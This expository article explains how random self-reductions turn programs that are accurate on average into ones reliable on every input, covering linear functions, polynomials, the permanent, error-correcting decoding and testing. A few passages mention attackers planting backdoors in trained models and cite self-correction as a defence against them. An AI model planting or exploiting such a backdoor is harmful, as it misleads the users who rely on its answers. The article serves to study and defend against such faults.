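# Turning Average-Case Accuracy into Worst-Case Reliability by Self-Correction

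## Accuracy on average and reliability on every input

In theoretical computer science, self-correction turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right, with high probability, on every input. It works for functions with a kind of symmetry called random self-reducibility, which means that the function's value at any input can be computed from its values at a few random inputs. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, trace this idea to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who introduced it in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. The first self-correctors, for hand-written programs, followed within a decade. A trained neural network is also a program that is right on most inputs and wrong on some, and usually nobody can say in advance which inputs it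 will get wrong.

### What an accuracy figure measures

A model's accuracy is defined only relative to a ground truth, the function f that the model should compute, and a probability distribution over the possible inputs. Its average-case accuracy is the probability that its output equals f(x) when x is drawn at random from that distribution. The error rate, ε, is one minus this accuracy. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks an algebra question of a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and gets the answer 42. The score measures the model's accuracy across the benchmarks, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer to Bob's question is correct.

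Average accuracy depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. SATNet, a neural network for learning logical constraints, solves 98.3% of the Sudoku puzzles in its original benchmark, where each puzzle shows between 31 and 42 digits. On puzzles that show 17 to 34 digits, its accuracy is 3.2%, although the rules are the same. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use this drop to argue that neural solvers need an outside check. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, treat a problem and its input distribution as a single object, a "distributional problem". They also describe an extreme distribution, very different from those people actually test on. For any problem in the class NP (roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check), an algorithm that does well on average under this distribution can be turned into one that does well in the worst case.

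Gyurik and Dunjko (2024) explain in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* that complexity theorists often use "average-case" for algorithms that never err but may answer "don't know", and "heuristic" for algorithms that can be wrong. Trained models are heuristics in this sense. Average-case accuracy, as defined above, differs from the complexity theorists' usage because it allows wrong answers.

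### A low error rate and a fixed input

A model that is 99.9% accurate on a million equally likely inputs might err on each input with probability 1 in 1,000, independently on every run. Or it might be deterministic, always wrong on the same 1,000 inputs and always right on the other 999,000. Its accuracy is the same in both cases because accuracy averages over both the choice of input and the model's randomness.

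The difference matters greatly to someone who needs the answer for one particular input. With the first model, taking the majority vote of three runs cuts the chance of error to about three in a million. With the second model, a thousand runs on one of its bad inputs all give the same wrong answer. The statement "there is a 0.1% chance that this answer is wrong" is fair for an input drawn at random from the distribution, but it may be false for a fixed input, where the true chance may be 100%. Ordinary testing is unlikely to show whether the model is right on that input, because a test on 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including it.

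Language models usually fall somewhere in between, because they pick each word at random from a computed set of probabilities. That randomness helps only if it favours the right answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Kong and colleagues cite a Sudoku network, AKOrN, that draws 4,096 samples per puzzle and votes among them, and still gets about 10.5% of the puzzles wrong on the shifted distribution. The inputs that matter also may not be random. An attacker can search for inputs the model gets wrong, or create them by planting a backdoor during training.

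A worst-case guarantee is a promise that holds for every single input. It can still involve chance, but only the chance in the procedure's own random choices, its "coins". Gyurik and Dunjko write the average-case condition for a randomised algorithm A with one probability inside another, and setting the worst-case condition beside it shows exactly what changes:

- Average case: Pr over x [ Pr over coins [ A(x) = f(x) ] ≥ 2/3 ] ≥ 1 − ε
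- Worst case: for every x, Pr over coins [ A(x) = f(x) ] ≥ 2/3

The condition no longer includes a probability over inputs. The remaining 2/3 is a convention and matters little, because each run uses fresh coin tosses. For a function with a single right answer, taking the majority over 101 independent runs brings the chance of failure below one in a thousand on every input. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses the same kind of condition for program checkers, which test whether a program is right on one given input. A checker must be correct with probability 2/3 over its own coin tosses, with no assumption about how the input was chosen.

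Kong and colleagues conclude that even if a model is 99.9% accurate, whether a specific output is correct is "unanswerable from the model alone". That seems right if only the output and the accuracy score are available. But the claim is too strong for functions whose values at different inputs constrain one another, because the model's answers on other inputs then provide information about the correct answer for this one.

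### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Many of the functions in question are defined over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) all work. The simplest finite fields come from arithmetic modulo a prime p, which uses only the numbers 0 to p − 1 and replaces every result by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 4 = 6. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 = 1. The modulus has to be prime for division to work. Modulo 6, no number times 2 gives 1, so division by 2 fails.

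This arithmetic is useful here because it can hide a number completely. Suppose x is fixed and r is chosen uniformly from 0 to 6, meaning each value is equally likely. As r runs through its seven values, x + r modulo 7 takes each of the seven values exactly once, so the sum is uniform whatever x is. Similarly, multiplying a fixed non-zero x by a uniformly random non-zero r modulo 7 gives a uniformly random non-zero number.

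Ordinary integers are harder to handle. If x and r both lie between 0 and 99, a sum of 198 shows that x is 99. Devadas and Rubinfeld, who work with integers of n binary digits, have to track whether a sum has passed 2ⁿ and adjust for it. Real numbers are harder still, because there is no uniform distribution over all of them.

### Random self-reductions

Erata and colleagues give a definition that separates the parts cleanly (they say "randomized" where older papers say "random"). A random self-reduction for f consists of query functions q₁, …, qₖ and a recovery function, here written rec. From the input x and a random value r, each query function computes another input, uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r). The recovery function then combines the values of f at those inputs:

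f(x) = rec(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)), for every x and every r.

The definition adds one requirement, and everything else leans on it: for every x, each uᵢ taken alone must be uniform over all inputs.

The discrete logarithm is an example that needs only one query. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every non-zero number. The discrete logarithm of x is the exponent k for which 3ᵏ = x, so the logarithm of 6 is 3. For a prime with hundreds of digits, no efficient way of finding k on an ordinary computer is publicly known. The query for x is u = x × 3ʳ, where r is a random exponent, so u is uniform over the non-zero numbers. The logarithm of u is the logarithm of x plus r, so the recovery function only has to subtract r. With x = 6 and r = 4, the query is 6 × 4 = 24, which is 3 modulo 7. The logarithm of 3 is 1, and 1 − 4 = −3, which equals 3 because exponents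 repeat every six steps.

When there is more than one query, each is uniform, but they are usually not independent. For example, if u₁ = x + r and u₂ = r, either query alone carries no information about x, but subtracting u₂ from u₁ gives x. Erata and colleagues describe using this for privacy. A weak device sends r to one powerful machine and x + r to another, and neither machine can determine x as long as the two do not communicate.

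Taken literally, the definition allows the recovery function to ignore the queries and compute f(x) from scratch. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) rules this out by requiring the recovery step to be asymptotically faster than computing f. Other definitions require only that the recovery step run in polynomial time, which rules this out only when f can't be computed in polynomial time.

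Suppose an imperfect model replaces f and has error rate ε on uniform inputs. It may be wrong every time on the wanted input x, but its answer to each query uᵢ is wrong with probability ε, whatever x is. The central idea of the subject is to randomise the input rather than rely on the model's own sampling. Drawing another sample from the model changes only its internal randomness on the same input. A random self-reduction changes the input, so it works just as well on a deterministic model. A self-corrector is a procedure that uses such a reduction to get the right answer at x with high probability.

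The self-corrector needs only black-box access, which means the ability to run the model on chosen inputs without seeing its code or weights. A customer of a hosted model has this access but may not have the right accuracy figure. ε has to be the error rate under the self-corrector's query distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs on which it calls the model. A model could be right on 99.9% of the numbers that people usually type in and wrong on nearly all uniformly random ones, and a self-corrector that calls it on uniformly random numbers would then get almost no correct answers.

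Erata and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which the recovery may fail with probability ρ over the choice of r, and may fail more often on a fraction ξ of the inputs. A small ρ is fairly harmless. Allowing more failures on some inputs gives up the worst-case guarantee, because the input someone cares about may be one of them.

### The other meaning of "self-correction"

Research on language models uses "self-correction" for something different. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) defines it as a model revisiting its own answer, critiquing or verifying it, and writing a revised one. The correction is "intrinsic" when the model gets no outside feedback. The question stays the same throughout, and no theorem guarantees that the second answer will be better than the first. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on 29 models.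 A second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 25.5 percentage points, but it also turned 19.1% of the initially right answers into wrong ones. In the older sense, the self-corrector is a separate and usually very simple program, and the model only answers its queries, without assessing its own work.

### Two ways to read a reduction

A worst-case to average-case reduction is a proof that an algorithm that succeeds on random inputs to one problem can be turned into an algorithm that succeeds on all inputs to the same problem or a different one. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) describes a self-corrector as the case in which the two problems are the same.

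Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues (2022), in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics*, point out that such a proof has two uses. The first is to design algorithms. A programmer can write a program that works on only a fraction of the inputs, which may be much easier, and use the reduction to extend it to all of them. The second is to show that a problem is hard on average. If no efficient algorithm is right on every input, then none is right on most random inputs, because the reduction would turn such an algorithm into one that is right on every input. According to *Average-Case Complexity of Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2025), few routes to average-case hardness are as direct as proving worst-case hardness first and then finding a random self-reduction for the problem.

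Cryptographers need the backward reading, because a cipher is useless if only a few keys are hard to break. Gyurik and Dunjko cite a result of Manuel Blum and Micali that, for the discrete logarithm, being right on any fraction of inputs noticeably above one half is as difficult as being right on all of them. The reduction repairs faulty programs for f if f is known to be easy, but if f is thought to be hard, the reduction is evidence that no program for f will ever be accurate enough to repair.

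In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the backward reading to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The task is to multiply a long list of permutations of five objects, which means finding the net effect of carrying them out in order. The permutations come from a set of 60 called A₅, so blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 60. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, and a standard conjecture implies that no such circuit of reasonable size gets every long list right. The paper scrambles a list by inserting random permutations between neighbours so that they cancel in the product, except at the two ends, where they are easy to undo. The scrambled list is uniformly random. It follows that, if the conjecture holds, these transformers can beat guessing by at most a negligible margin on long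 uniformly random lists, however they were trained.

The conclusion depends on the uniform distribution. He and colleagues also consider a distribution over lists of length n where, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, at most three permutations move anything. A simple fixed-depth circuit gets every list of that kind right, so its average-case accuracy is within 2⁻ⁿ of perfect, but under the same conjecture it still gets some list wrong.

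## Correcting programs for linear functions and polynomials

The input distribution already mattered in the cryptography from which the subject grew. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) discusses Michael Rabin's concern that the RSA cipher might be hard to invert in general but easy to invert for a large percentage of messages. Rabin's own cipher encrypts x as x² modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes that only the receiver knows. Decrypting means finding a square root modulo N. Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots for 1% of the squares modulo N can also factor N.

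Leaving aside numbers that share a factor with N, every square modulo N has four square roots, in two pairs, ±x and ±y. Since x² = y² modulo N, N divides (x − y)(x + y). But N divides neither x − y nor x + y, so the greatest common divisor of N and x − y is one of the two primes. Suppose a "magic box" returns a root for 1% of the squares, and we pick x at random and give the box x². Since x² is the same whichever of its roots we picked, a returned root comes from the other pair half the time. Each attempt therefore factors N with probability 0.5%, and 200 attempts are enough on average. For example, if N = 77 and x = 9, the square is 81, which is 4 modulo 77. If the box returns 2, then 9 − 2 = 7 divides 77. Someone who has the factors can quickly find roots of every square, so a box that works on 1% of squares is enough to find roots of all of them.

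Goldwasser and Micali object that messages are not random numbers. English sentences, written as numbers, are so sparse that a random number modulo N is practically never one of them. A box that finds roots only for the squares of sentences would break the cipher completely, but it would not help factor N. It would almost always return nothing for the square of a random number, and if someone squared a sentence and gave it the result, it would return the sentence they started with. Rabin's 1% is a share of uniformly random squares, not of the squares of messages people send.

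Their own cipher depends on the question of whether a number q is a square modulo N. A quick calculation rules out half of all numbers. Exactly half of the rest are squares, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell which without the factors of N. The question has a random self-reduction, which multiplies q by r² for a random r. If q is a square, the product is a uniformly random square, and if not, it is a uniformly random non-square from the undecided half. A program that is right on 51% of the undecided numbers must answer "square" 2 percentage points more often on random squares than on random non-squares. To decide whether q is a square, anyone can measure how often the program answers "square" on the squares of random numbers and on q × r² for many random values of r, then compare the two rates. Tens of thousands of calls are enough to decide reliably for any q.

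### Linear functions

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used such reductions to correct programs in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, which appeared at a conference in 1990 and in full in 1993. Richard Lipton had much the same idea at about the same time. His first example, which *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* reproduces, is very simple. It computes f(x) = x with an unreliable program P by picking a random r and returning P(x + r) − P(r).

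The same line of code works for every linear function. The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* define f as linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where "+" can be any suitable operation on a finite set, such as addition modulo n. Multiplication by a constant modulo n is linear.

Suppose P is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs. Because f is linear, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. If r is uniformly random, so is x + r, and P(x + r) and P(r) are each wrong with probability ε. The two queries depend on each other, but by the union bound, the probability that at least one answer is wrong is still at most the sum of the two probabilities. So for every x, P(x + r) − P(r) is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

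The argument holds wherever the errors are, even if an adversary who knows x and the corrector's code places them, as long as r is chosen afterwards and the fraction of inputs with errors stays at ε. However, P must answer each call without regard to the others. A program that remembered its last input could be written to subtract r from x + r, recover x, and return a wrong answer.

One round may still fail, so the corrector runs many rounds with fresh values of r and returns the most common result. If each round fails with probability at most q, and q is below 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value) limits the chance that half or more of m rounds fail:

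Pr[ majority fails ] ≤ exp( −2m(1/2 − q)² )

For linear functions q = 2ε, so this analysis works only for error rates below 25%. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the example of a program for remainders that is correct on 80% of inputs, which makes each round correct with probability at least 60%. By the inequality, 921 rounds then reduce the chance of failure to 10⁻⁸. At ε = 5%, 58 rounds are enough.

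Warmbrand, too, requires the corrector's own work, excluding calls to P, to be faster than computing f directly. Lipton's identity example fails this condition because a program that can add r to x can also return x. Warmbrand's second condition is that the corrector's total running time, including the calls, be at most a constant factor longer than P's.

### Multiplication modulo n

Multiplication meets both conditions, because addition takes much less computation than multiplication. Suppose P(x, y) should return x × y modulo n but is wrong on a share ε of all pairs. Splitting only x, into r and x − r, and adding P(r, y) to P(x − r, y) is not enough, because both calls have y as their second argument. If P's errors include every pair with that y, the corrector fails every time.

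Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld split both factors. Pick x₁ and y₁ independently and uniformly, and set x₂ = x − x₁ and y₂ = y − y₁, all modulo n. Then

x × y = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ (modulo n).

For example, the random choices for multiplying 37 by 58 modulo 100 might be x₁ = 81 and y₁ = 23, which give x₂ = 56 and y₂ = 35. The four products modulo 100 are 63, 35, 88 and 60. Their sum is 246, or 46 modulo 100, which matches the last two digits of 37 × 58 = 2,146.

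Each of the four calls, taken alone, is on a uniformly random pair, because each part of x and each part of y is uniform and the parts of x are independent of the parts of y. So each call is wrong with probability ε, whatever x and y are. The corrector does the final additions itself, without calling P, so it must be able to add reliably.

At an error rate of ε = 5%, a round fails with probability at most 20%. A majority vote over 101 rounds, which takes 404 calls to the program, fails with probability at most exp(−18.18), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose here, and a sharper calculation gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Every 13 or so additional rounds reduce the Hoeffding bound by another factor of ten. Warmbrand's version allows an error rate of 1/16, so a round can fail with probability up to 1/4. It uses 12 ln(1/β) rounds for a failure probability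 of β, which is 222 rounds for β = 10⁻⁸.

To multiply ordinary whole numbers x and y with n binary digits, the corrector splits each into two parts modulo 2ⁿ and notes whether each pair of parts adds up to 2ⁿ or more. If a pair does, the sum of the four products is too large by a known amount. Correcting this takes only additions and multiplications by powers of 2, which just shift binary digits. Warmbrand also lists correctors of this type for modular exponentiation and for the multiplication of matrices and of polynomials over a finite field.

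Engineers now use these correctors to protect cryptographic hardware. An attacker can make a chip miscalculate by disturbing its voltage at the right moment, and one faulty signature from the most common form of RSA can reveal the secret key. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* replaces each vulnerable operation with several calls on randomised inputs and a majority vote. The randomised inputs also reduce how much the chip's power consumption reveals about the secret, by two orders of magnitude in the paper's measurements.

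### Errors that fill one row

A published example shows how much depends on every query being uniform over all inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, introduce self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of its inputs. They correct its addition with

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ),

where u is uniformly random. The u added to x cancels the u subtracted from y. Three calls at 15% each give a failure probability of at most 45% per round, just low enough for a majority vote.

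The paper assumes, however, that the wrong inputs are "chosen independently at random", and the example needs that assumption. In a table of all additions, with a row for each first argument, every call P(x, +, u) falls in row x. If errors are scattered at random, about 15% of that row is wrong. The chance that the row is much worse than average shrinks exponentially with n, and the paper's error bound includes a term for it.

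An adversary could defeat C by concentrating the errors in one place. Suppose P(x, +, u) returns x + u + 1 for every u, and P is correct everywhere else. Only a 1/n share of all additions are wrong, so for n = 1,000,000 the program is 99.9999% accurate on additions. Yet every round of C gives a wrong answer for x + y, so voting over more rounds doesn't help. An adversary could also target the outer call. When the inner calls are right, its two arguments always add up to x + y, and only a 1/n share of all pairs do.

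Splitting both numbers, as for multiplication, doesn't solve this problem, because the corrector would have to add the pieces back together, and addition is the unreliable operation. The example is correct as Goldwasser and colleagues state it, and they use it only to introduce the idea. In their constructions against backdoors, where an attacker does choose where the errors occur, each query follows the full input distribution.

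### Polynomials on a random line

Lipton's more general result covers polynomials in any number of variables over a finite field. The degree d of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x²y + z has degree 3. A polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables can have about 47 trillion coefficients, but Lipton's corrector finds the polynomial's value at any point from 11 calls to the program. *Lecture 16* (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007) also credits Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum with the idea.

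Let x be the point of interest, a list of m field elements, and let f be the polynomial that P should compute. The corrector picks another such list b uniformly at random. As t runs through the field, the points x + tb form a line that passes through x at t = 0. Along this line, f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so its values at any d + 1 points determine it. The corrector calls P at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1, fits a polynomial of degree at most d to the answers, and returns its value at t = 0. The field needs at least d + 2 elements so that these values of t are all different and none is zero.

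For any fixed nonzero t, tb is uniform, so x + tb is too. Each call is therefore wrong with probability ε, and by the union bound the round fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε.

The fitting step is a weighted sum whose weights don't depend on f, x or b. For degree 2, the formula is f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b). For example, if f(x, y) = xy modulo 7, the point is (2, 3) and b = (1, 4), then the three queries are (3, 0), (4, 4) and (5, 1), where f equals 0, 2 and 5. The weighted sum is 0 − 6 + 5 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7 and matches f(2, 3) = 2 × 3 = 6.

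Since xy is a polynomial of degree 2, this is another corrector for multiplication. It makes three calls instead of the earlier corrector's four, so at ε = 5% a round fails at most 15% of the time. The four-call method works for every modulus, but this one needs a suitable modulus, such as a prime above 3. Modulo 100, for example, the query x + 2b would differ from x only by even numbers, so it wouldn't be uniform.

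### Decoding instead of fitting

The bound (d + 1)ε grows with the degree because the fit uses d + 1 answers and a single wrong one ruins it. Majority voting needs the bound to be below 1/2, so the program's error rate must be under 4.5% at degree 10 and under 0.5% at degree 100. Querying more points than the fit needs, and treating wrong answers as errors in a codeword, removes this problem.

The values of a low-degree polynomial at many points form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, which *Unique Decoding of Reed–Solomon and Related Codes for Semi-Adversarial Errors* calls the most fundamental class of algebraic error-correcting codes. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose the corrector has s answers, at most e of them wrong. If two such polynomials each disagreed with at most e answers, they would agree with each other at s − 2e points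 or more. This is impossible when s − 2e is greater than d, so only one polynomial fits. An expository article by Lin gives this limit as e ≤ (s − d − 1)/2 and notes that almost half the values can be wrong when the degree is a hundredth of the number of points.

Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch found a fast method that avoids trying every possible set of wrong answers, which would take far too long. Let p(t) be the true polynomial on the line, yᵢ the program's answer at the point tᵢ, and E(t) a polynomial that is zero exactly at the points where the answer is wrong. If Q is the product of p and E, then Q(tᵢ) = yᵢE(tᵢ) at every point, because either yᵢ is right or both sides are zero. Q and E are unknown, but these equations are linear in their coefficients, so ordinary elimination solves them. Dividing Q by E gives p, and p(0) is the value of f at x.

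Suppose the degree is 10, the error rate is 5% and we use 100 points on the line. The fitting method's failure bound is 11 × 5% = 55%, which is useless. Decoding succeeds with up to 44 wrong answers, and the expected number is 5. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 45 or more wrong answers is at most 5/45, so the decoder fails at most about 11% of the time. Voting over repeated runs reduces this further. With enough points, the failure bound approaches 2ε for any degree, so voting works for any error rate below 25%.

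Markov's inequality is weak, but it is hard to avoid on a line. All the queries depend on the single random choice b, so the wrong answers may be concentrated on a few lines. A curve x + tb + t²c, with b and c both random, fixes this. Any two of its points (other than x itself) are independent of each other, so the share of wrong answers on the curve is usually close to ε. However, f has degree up to 2d along the curve. At d = 10, with ε = 45% and 10,000 points, the share of wrong answers has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and decoding works up to 49.9%. By Chebyshev's inequality, the corrected program is therefore right on any given input with probability at least about 99%, although it needs 10,000 calls to the original program and a field with more than 10,000 elements.

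| Method at degree 10 | Calls per round | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting on a line | 11 | 4.5% |
| Decoding on a line | 100 | 22.5% |
| Decoding on a curve | 10,000 | about 49% |

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, and Gemmell and Sudan (1992), in *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials*, developed these stronger correctors. Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdős-Rényi Hypergraphs*, state the resulting guarantee that when the degree is at most a twentieth of the field's size, the program need only be right on slightly more than half of all inputs. No corrector that returns a single answer can do better using only calls to the program, because the program could follow one polynomial on half of the inputs and another on the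 other half, and its answers would not show which was intended. Below half, a corrector can at best return a short list of candidates.

### The permanent

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. It is the determinant without the minus signs, so for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad + bc. A 30 × 30 matrix has about 2.7 × 10³² such products. Gaussian elimination computes determinants quickly, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for permanents. Such a method could be used to count the solutions of any problem in NP.

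The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products of n entries, so it is a polynomial of degree n in n² variables, and Lipton's corrector applies. To find the permanent of a matrix M modulo a prime p greater than n + 1, the corrector picks a random matrix X, calls the program on M + X, M + 2X, …, M + (n + 1)X, and fits a polynomial of degree n to the answers. The value of that polynomial at 0 is its answer for M. If the program's error rate is at most 1/(3(n + 1)), or about 1.1% for n = 30, each round succeeds with probability at least 2/3. Decoding on a curve raises the tolerable error rate to nearly one half if the prime is large enough. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent over the integers is at most n!, so the corrector can recover it by working modulo several primes whose product is larger than n! and combining the remainders.

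The contrapositive of the theorem is that if no efficient algorithm computes the permanent of every matrix modulo a large prime, then no efficient program, trained or hand-written, is correct on noticeably more than half of uniformly random matrices. The size of the prime matters because, as Sudan and colleagues point out, 1 and −1 are equal modulo 2, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

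The corrector's queries don't resemble the original input. To compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, the corrector needs a program that is accurate on matrices of large random numbers. Boix-Adserà and colleagues faced this problem when counting k-cliques, groups of k nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. The number of k-cliques is a low-degree polynomial in the entries of the table of links. But the corrector's queries fill that table with random numbers modulo p, and a program that counts cliques in networks accepts only zeros and ones.

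They solve this by writing each random number in binary, modulo p, so that every digit gives a table of zeros and ones close to an ordinary random network. One query then turns into a weighted sum of clique counts over many networks. With k = 4 there are six links per clique, so eight binary digits would mean 8⁶ = 262,144 networks. The program has to count the cliques in all of them correctly to answer the query. As a result, even for networks with many links, the program's error rate has to shrink, though slowly, as the networks grow. An earlier reduction by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum has a much looser accuracy requirement, since it works with a program that is wrong almost all the time, but it applies only to an artificial distribution of networks.

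### Testing without the right answers

All these correctors assume that P is right on most inputs. The usual way to check this is to compare its answers with known correct ones, but for a hard function there may be none. Warmbrand notes that agreement with a second program is poor evidence, because two programmers can easily make the same mistake. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld instead compare P's answers with one another. For a linear function, their test picks x and y at random, checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y), and repeats this many times.

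A program with error rate ε fails each check with probability at most 3ε, since each of the check's three queries is uniform. It is harder to show the converse, that a program that rarely fails must be close to a linear function. The proof uses the self-corrector. Suppose P fails a check with probability δ, less than 1/6, and let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + r) − P(r) over all r.

P and g agree on all but at most a 2δ fraction of inputs. Wherever P(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the values of r give P(x + r) − P(r) ≠ P(x), and each of those is a failed check.

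The vote that defines g is also lopsided. For a fixed x and independent random r and s, P(x + r) + P(s) and P(x + s) + P(r) should both equal P(x + r + s), and each differs from it with probability δ. The votes from r and s agree when the two sums are equal, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The winner therefore gets at least that share of all votes.

Finally, g is exactly linear. For any x and y, and a random r, each of these three equations fails with probability at most 2δ:

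- g(x) = P(x + r) − P(r)
- g(y) = P(x + y + r) − P(x + r)
- g(x + y) = P(x + y + r) − P(r)

Because 6δ is less than 1, some r satisfies all three equations. The right-hand sides of the first two add up to that of the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

Passing the test is therefore strong evidence that P is close to some linear function, but that function may not be the intended one. A program that always returns 0 passes every check, as does one that multiplies by 3 when it should multiply by 5. Two different linear functions disagree on at least half of all inputs, and if P is close to the wrong one, the self-corrector will reliably return wrong answers on those inputs.

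Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld close this gap with a second check, the neighbour test, which uses the known value f(1). For a linear function modulo n, this value determines all the others. The test picks a random z and checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + f(1). A program that is close to a linear function with a different value at 1 fails almost every time. Multiplication of ordinary whole numbers doesn't need the second check, because when x₁ + x₂ passes 2ⁿ, the first check has to include a correction of y × 2ⁿ, and a program that always returns 0 then fails.

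Warmbrand gives figures for modular multiplication. The test accepts programs with an error rate of at most 1/864 and rejects those with an error rate of 1/16 or more, each with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 1%, it takes about 6,900 linearity checks and 190 neighbour checks, or about 21,000 calls in total. There is no guarantee for programs with error rates in between. A program that is wrong on a random 5% of inputs would fail about 14% of the linearity checks, far above the 1/144 that the test allows, so the test would reject it even though the corrector for multiplication could repair it.

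A pass establishes only a bound on the average error under the uniform distribution, but that bound is all the corrector needs.

A similar test for polynomials calls P at d + 2 points on a random line and checks that a single polynomial of degree d passes through all the answers. Again, passing shows only that P is close to some low-degree polynomial, and showing that this polynomial is f requires another fact about f. For the permanent, one such fact is the expansion along the first row, which multiplies each entry in that row by the permanent of the matrix left after deleting the entry's row and column, then adds the products. This relates permanents of n × n matrices to those of (n − 1) × (n − 1) matrices, and so on down to a 1 × 1 matrix, whose permanent is its only entry.

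## List decoding when the model is wrong too often

When a model's answers no longer determine a single function, a corrector can still return a short list of candidates that includes the right one. This is called list decoding, and *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (Kumar and Ron-Zewi, 2026) traces it to work by Peter Elias and John Wozencraft in the 1950s. A list becomes necessary once the model's error rate reaches half the minimum distance, the smallest share of inputs on which two possible functions differ. Below that rate, only one function is close enough to the model to be the ground truth.

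Two different low-degree polynomials over a large field differ at almost every point, which is why decoding on a curve tolerates error rates near one half. The limit is lower for functions with only two possible outputs. For example, a program that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 only when both are 1 agrees with each of the functions x₁ and x₂ on three of the four inputs. If the ground truth is one of these two functions, there is no way to tell which from the program's answers. Both are linear modulo 2, so a better proof could not raise the 25% limit for correcting linear functions by majority vote.

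### Parities and Fourier coefficients

A parity function returns the sum modulo 2 of a fixed subset of its n input bits. Lₐ denotes the parity whose subset is marked by the 1s in the n-bit string a. There are 2ⁿ parities, and any two different ones disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Their sum modulo 2 is itself a parity over at least one bit, and flipping any one of those bits flips its value, so it equals 1 on half of the inputs.

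To measure how well a program P matches a parity, write the outputs 0 and 1 as +1 and −1. The Fourier coefficient of P at a is the average of P(x) × Lₐ(x) over all inputs x. Every agreement contributes +1 and every disagreement −1, so, as Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, puts it in a slightly different form,

coefficient = 2 × (share of inputs on which P and Lₐ agree) − 1.

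Agreement on 60% of inputs therefore means a coefficient of 0.2, and agreement on 50%, which blind guessing achieves, means a coefficient of 0.

By Parseval's identity, the squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients add up to 1. The parities behave like perpendicular directions in space because the product of two different parities averages to 0. There are as many parities as inputs, so P is a sum of parities weighted by their coefficients. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of the squared coefficients equals the squared length of P, which is the average of P(x)². That average is 1 because P(x) is always +1 or −1. In the two-bit example, the coefficients are 1/2 for x₁, 1/2 for x₂, 1/2 for the parity that selects no bits and −1/2 for x₁ + x₂, and their squares add up to 1.

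The identity limits the length of the list. A parity that agrees with P on at least 60% of inputs has a coefficient of at least 0.2, whose square contributes at least 0.04 to a total of 1. At most 25 parities can therefore agree with P this often, regardless of input length. For agreement of at least 1/2 + γ, the limit is 1/(4γ²), which gives 2,500 parities at 51%.

The list can be long. For example, a program that returns the majority of 15 bits agrees with each of those bits on 60.5% of inputs. Each bit is itself a parity, so at least 15 parities pass the 60% threshold.

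### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities on 100-bit inputs, far too many to try one by one. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a fast way to find the few that match. If P agrees with Lₐ on 60% of inputs, the corrector for linear functions, which computes P(z + r) − P(r), may be wrong in 80% of its rounds. Goldreich and Levin's method makes only the first call, P(z + r), and guesses the second value. The guess is a single bit, so there are only two possibilities to try.

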